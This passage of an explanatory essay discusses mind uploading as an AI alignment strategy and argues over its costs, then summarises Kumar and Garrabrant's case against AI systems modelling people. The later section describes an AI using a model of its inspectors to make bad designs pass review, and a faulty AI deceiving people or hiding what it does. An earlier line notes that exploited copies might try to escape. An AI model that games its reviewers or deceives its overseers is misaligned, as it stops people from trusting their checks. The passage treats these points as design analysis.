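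Emulations might need protection as well. Another critic of Wyeth's plan worried that owners could run copies on private servers and secretly do whatever they liked to them. Democratic governments are stable partly because citizens could rise up against them, and a copy on someone else's server can't do that. The critic therefore expected governments to eventually stop defending the copies' rights. Wyeth thought nobody could predict such a society in this much detail, and hoped the first emulations would help write its rules. *3. Uploading* suggests that an original and all her copies should share one vote and one set of rights, which would at least stop people from winning elections by duplicating themselves.

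Alice would face a small version of this conflict. Her copy remembers buying the house and may want to live in it, but she expects it to do her paperwork all day without pay. Wyeth says he would not exploit his own copy, but concedes that an exploited copy might try to escape and take back the life it regards as its own.

Wyeth admits that strong sufficiency fails for many people because of what they want for themselves. If Alice wants to attend her niece's wedding in person, her copy either wants Alice to be there or wants to be there itself. The copy serves her only in the first case. Wyeth notes that his scheme has to "re-centre" the original's values on the copy, so that Alice counts the copy's achievements as her own. That may not work for someone who cares a great deal about exactly who gets to do things.

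### Values that are not finished

The copy also inherits whatever Alice has not yet decided. People have conflicting drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences, and the critic who doubted that imitation would generalize asked whether there are correct ways to turn these into consistent values. If there are none to discover, Alice can only reflect until she makes up her mind.

If there are no correct methods to discover, running Alice may be the only way to find out what she would conclude, which favours emulation. If there are, a copy may lack the ability or the desire to find them, in which case a perfect successor could not be a copy. Wyeth thinks the first view is basically right, but says his plan doesn't depend on it. Some of the emulations might work out the correct answer or build an AI that could, and they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

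The critic feared what the others would do in the meantime with the resources of whole galaxies. Choosing only people with a talent for philosophy would reduce this risk, but such people are more likely than the general public to be atheists, and much of humanity might object to being represented by them. The critic would prefer to pause AI development for several decades, to learn how to make reliable progress in philosophy and to enhance human intelligence. Wyeth would also welcome a pause but doubts that a very long one is achievable, because enforcement becomes harder as computing gets cheaper. The disagreement matters less for Alice's savings than for the galaxies, since an ordinary person can manage a household even with unfinished values.

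### The cost in capability

Developers are already making more capable systems without copying anyone. Wyeth accepts that his method would carry an "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to get a system with the right values. An emulation can run faster on more hardware, but he expects this to use computing power much less efficiently than training a large model and then improving it by reinforcement learning.

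If copies of people were less efficient than other AI systems by only a constant factor, many people might accept that. A copy that needed ten times as much hardware would still be attractive to someone who trusted herself more than a chatbot. Wyeth guesses that the gap would grow, because human brains are inefficient and not designed to improve themselves quickly. A critic imagined a company that uses only emulations competing with one that builds minds from the ground up, with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The second company would probably win.

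Emulations could write conventional software for themselves without changing their values, but Wyeth doubts that this would close the gap. They would eventually have to make themselves more rational while keeping their values intact, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. He hopes they would have time to find out how, perhaps by doing alignment research at 100 times human speed while regulators hold back more dangerous systems. In that case emulation would be a step towards some later solution, and would depend on an agreement to let emulations catch up.

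### Reasons not to model people at all

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, question whether an AI should contain a model of people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they use the example of an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. People inspect the design before building it, but their inspection is weaker evidence that the design is good if the AI knows what inspectors like.

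Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about people, perhaps 10% of its bad designs also look good, so 90% of approved designs are good. If a model of the inspectors helps it make 80% of its bad designs look good, only 53% of approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past exam papers. Her mark is weaker evidence of what she knows than it would be if she had studied the subject.

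A model of a person also makes mistakes in the code more dangerous. A misplaced minus sign may only make an AI that solves abstract puzzles useless, but it would make an AI that knows exactly what Alice values pursue exactly what she hates. Even without such an error, blackmailers could pressure an AI that cares about what Alice values by threatening those things. A good psychological model of her would also help a faulty AI deceive her or hide what it was doing.

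A detailed enough model might even be conscious, in which case engineers could make it suffer without knowing. Since people have goals, a model of a person may also contain a part with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is more likely in a system designed to predict people, though probably only slightly.

Avoiding human models also has drawbacks. An AI that knows nothing about people needs someone to specify exactly what it should do, and people are bad at that. Even a transport problem contains information about the passengers, and some jobs may require an understanding of people. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their arguments are decisive. They want more research on safe AI without human models, and they advise designers to choose early, because a model of people is best done either very well or not at all. Alice could use a system without one to calculate her tax or compare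 savings accounts. But her gifts and her medical care depend on what she and her relatives want, so a system that handled those would need a human model.
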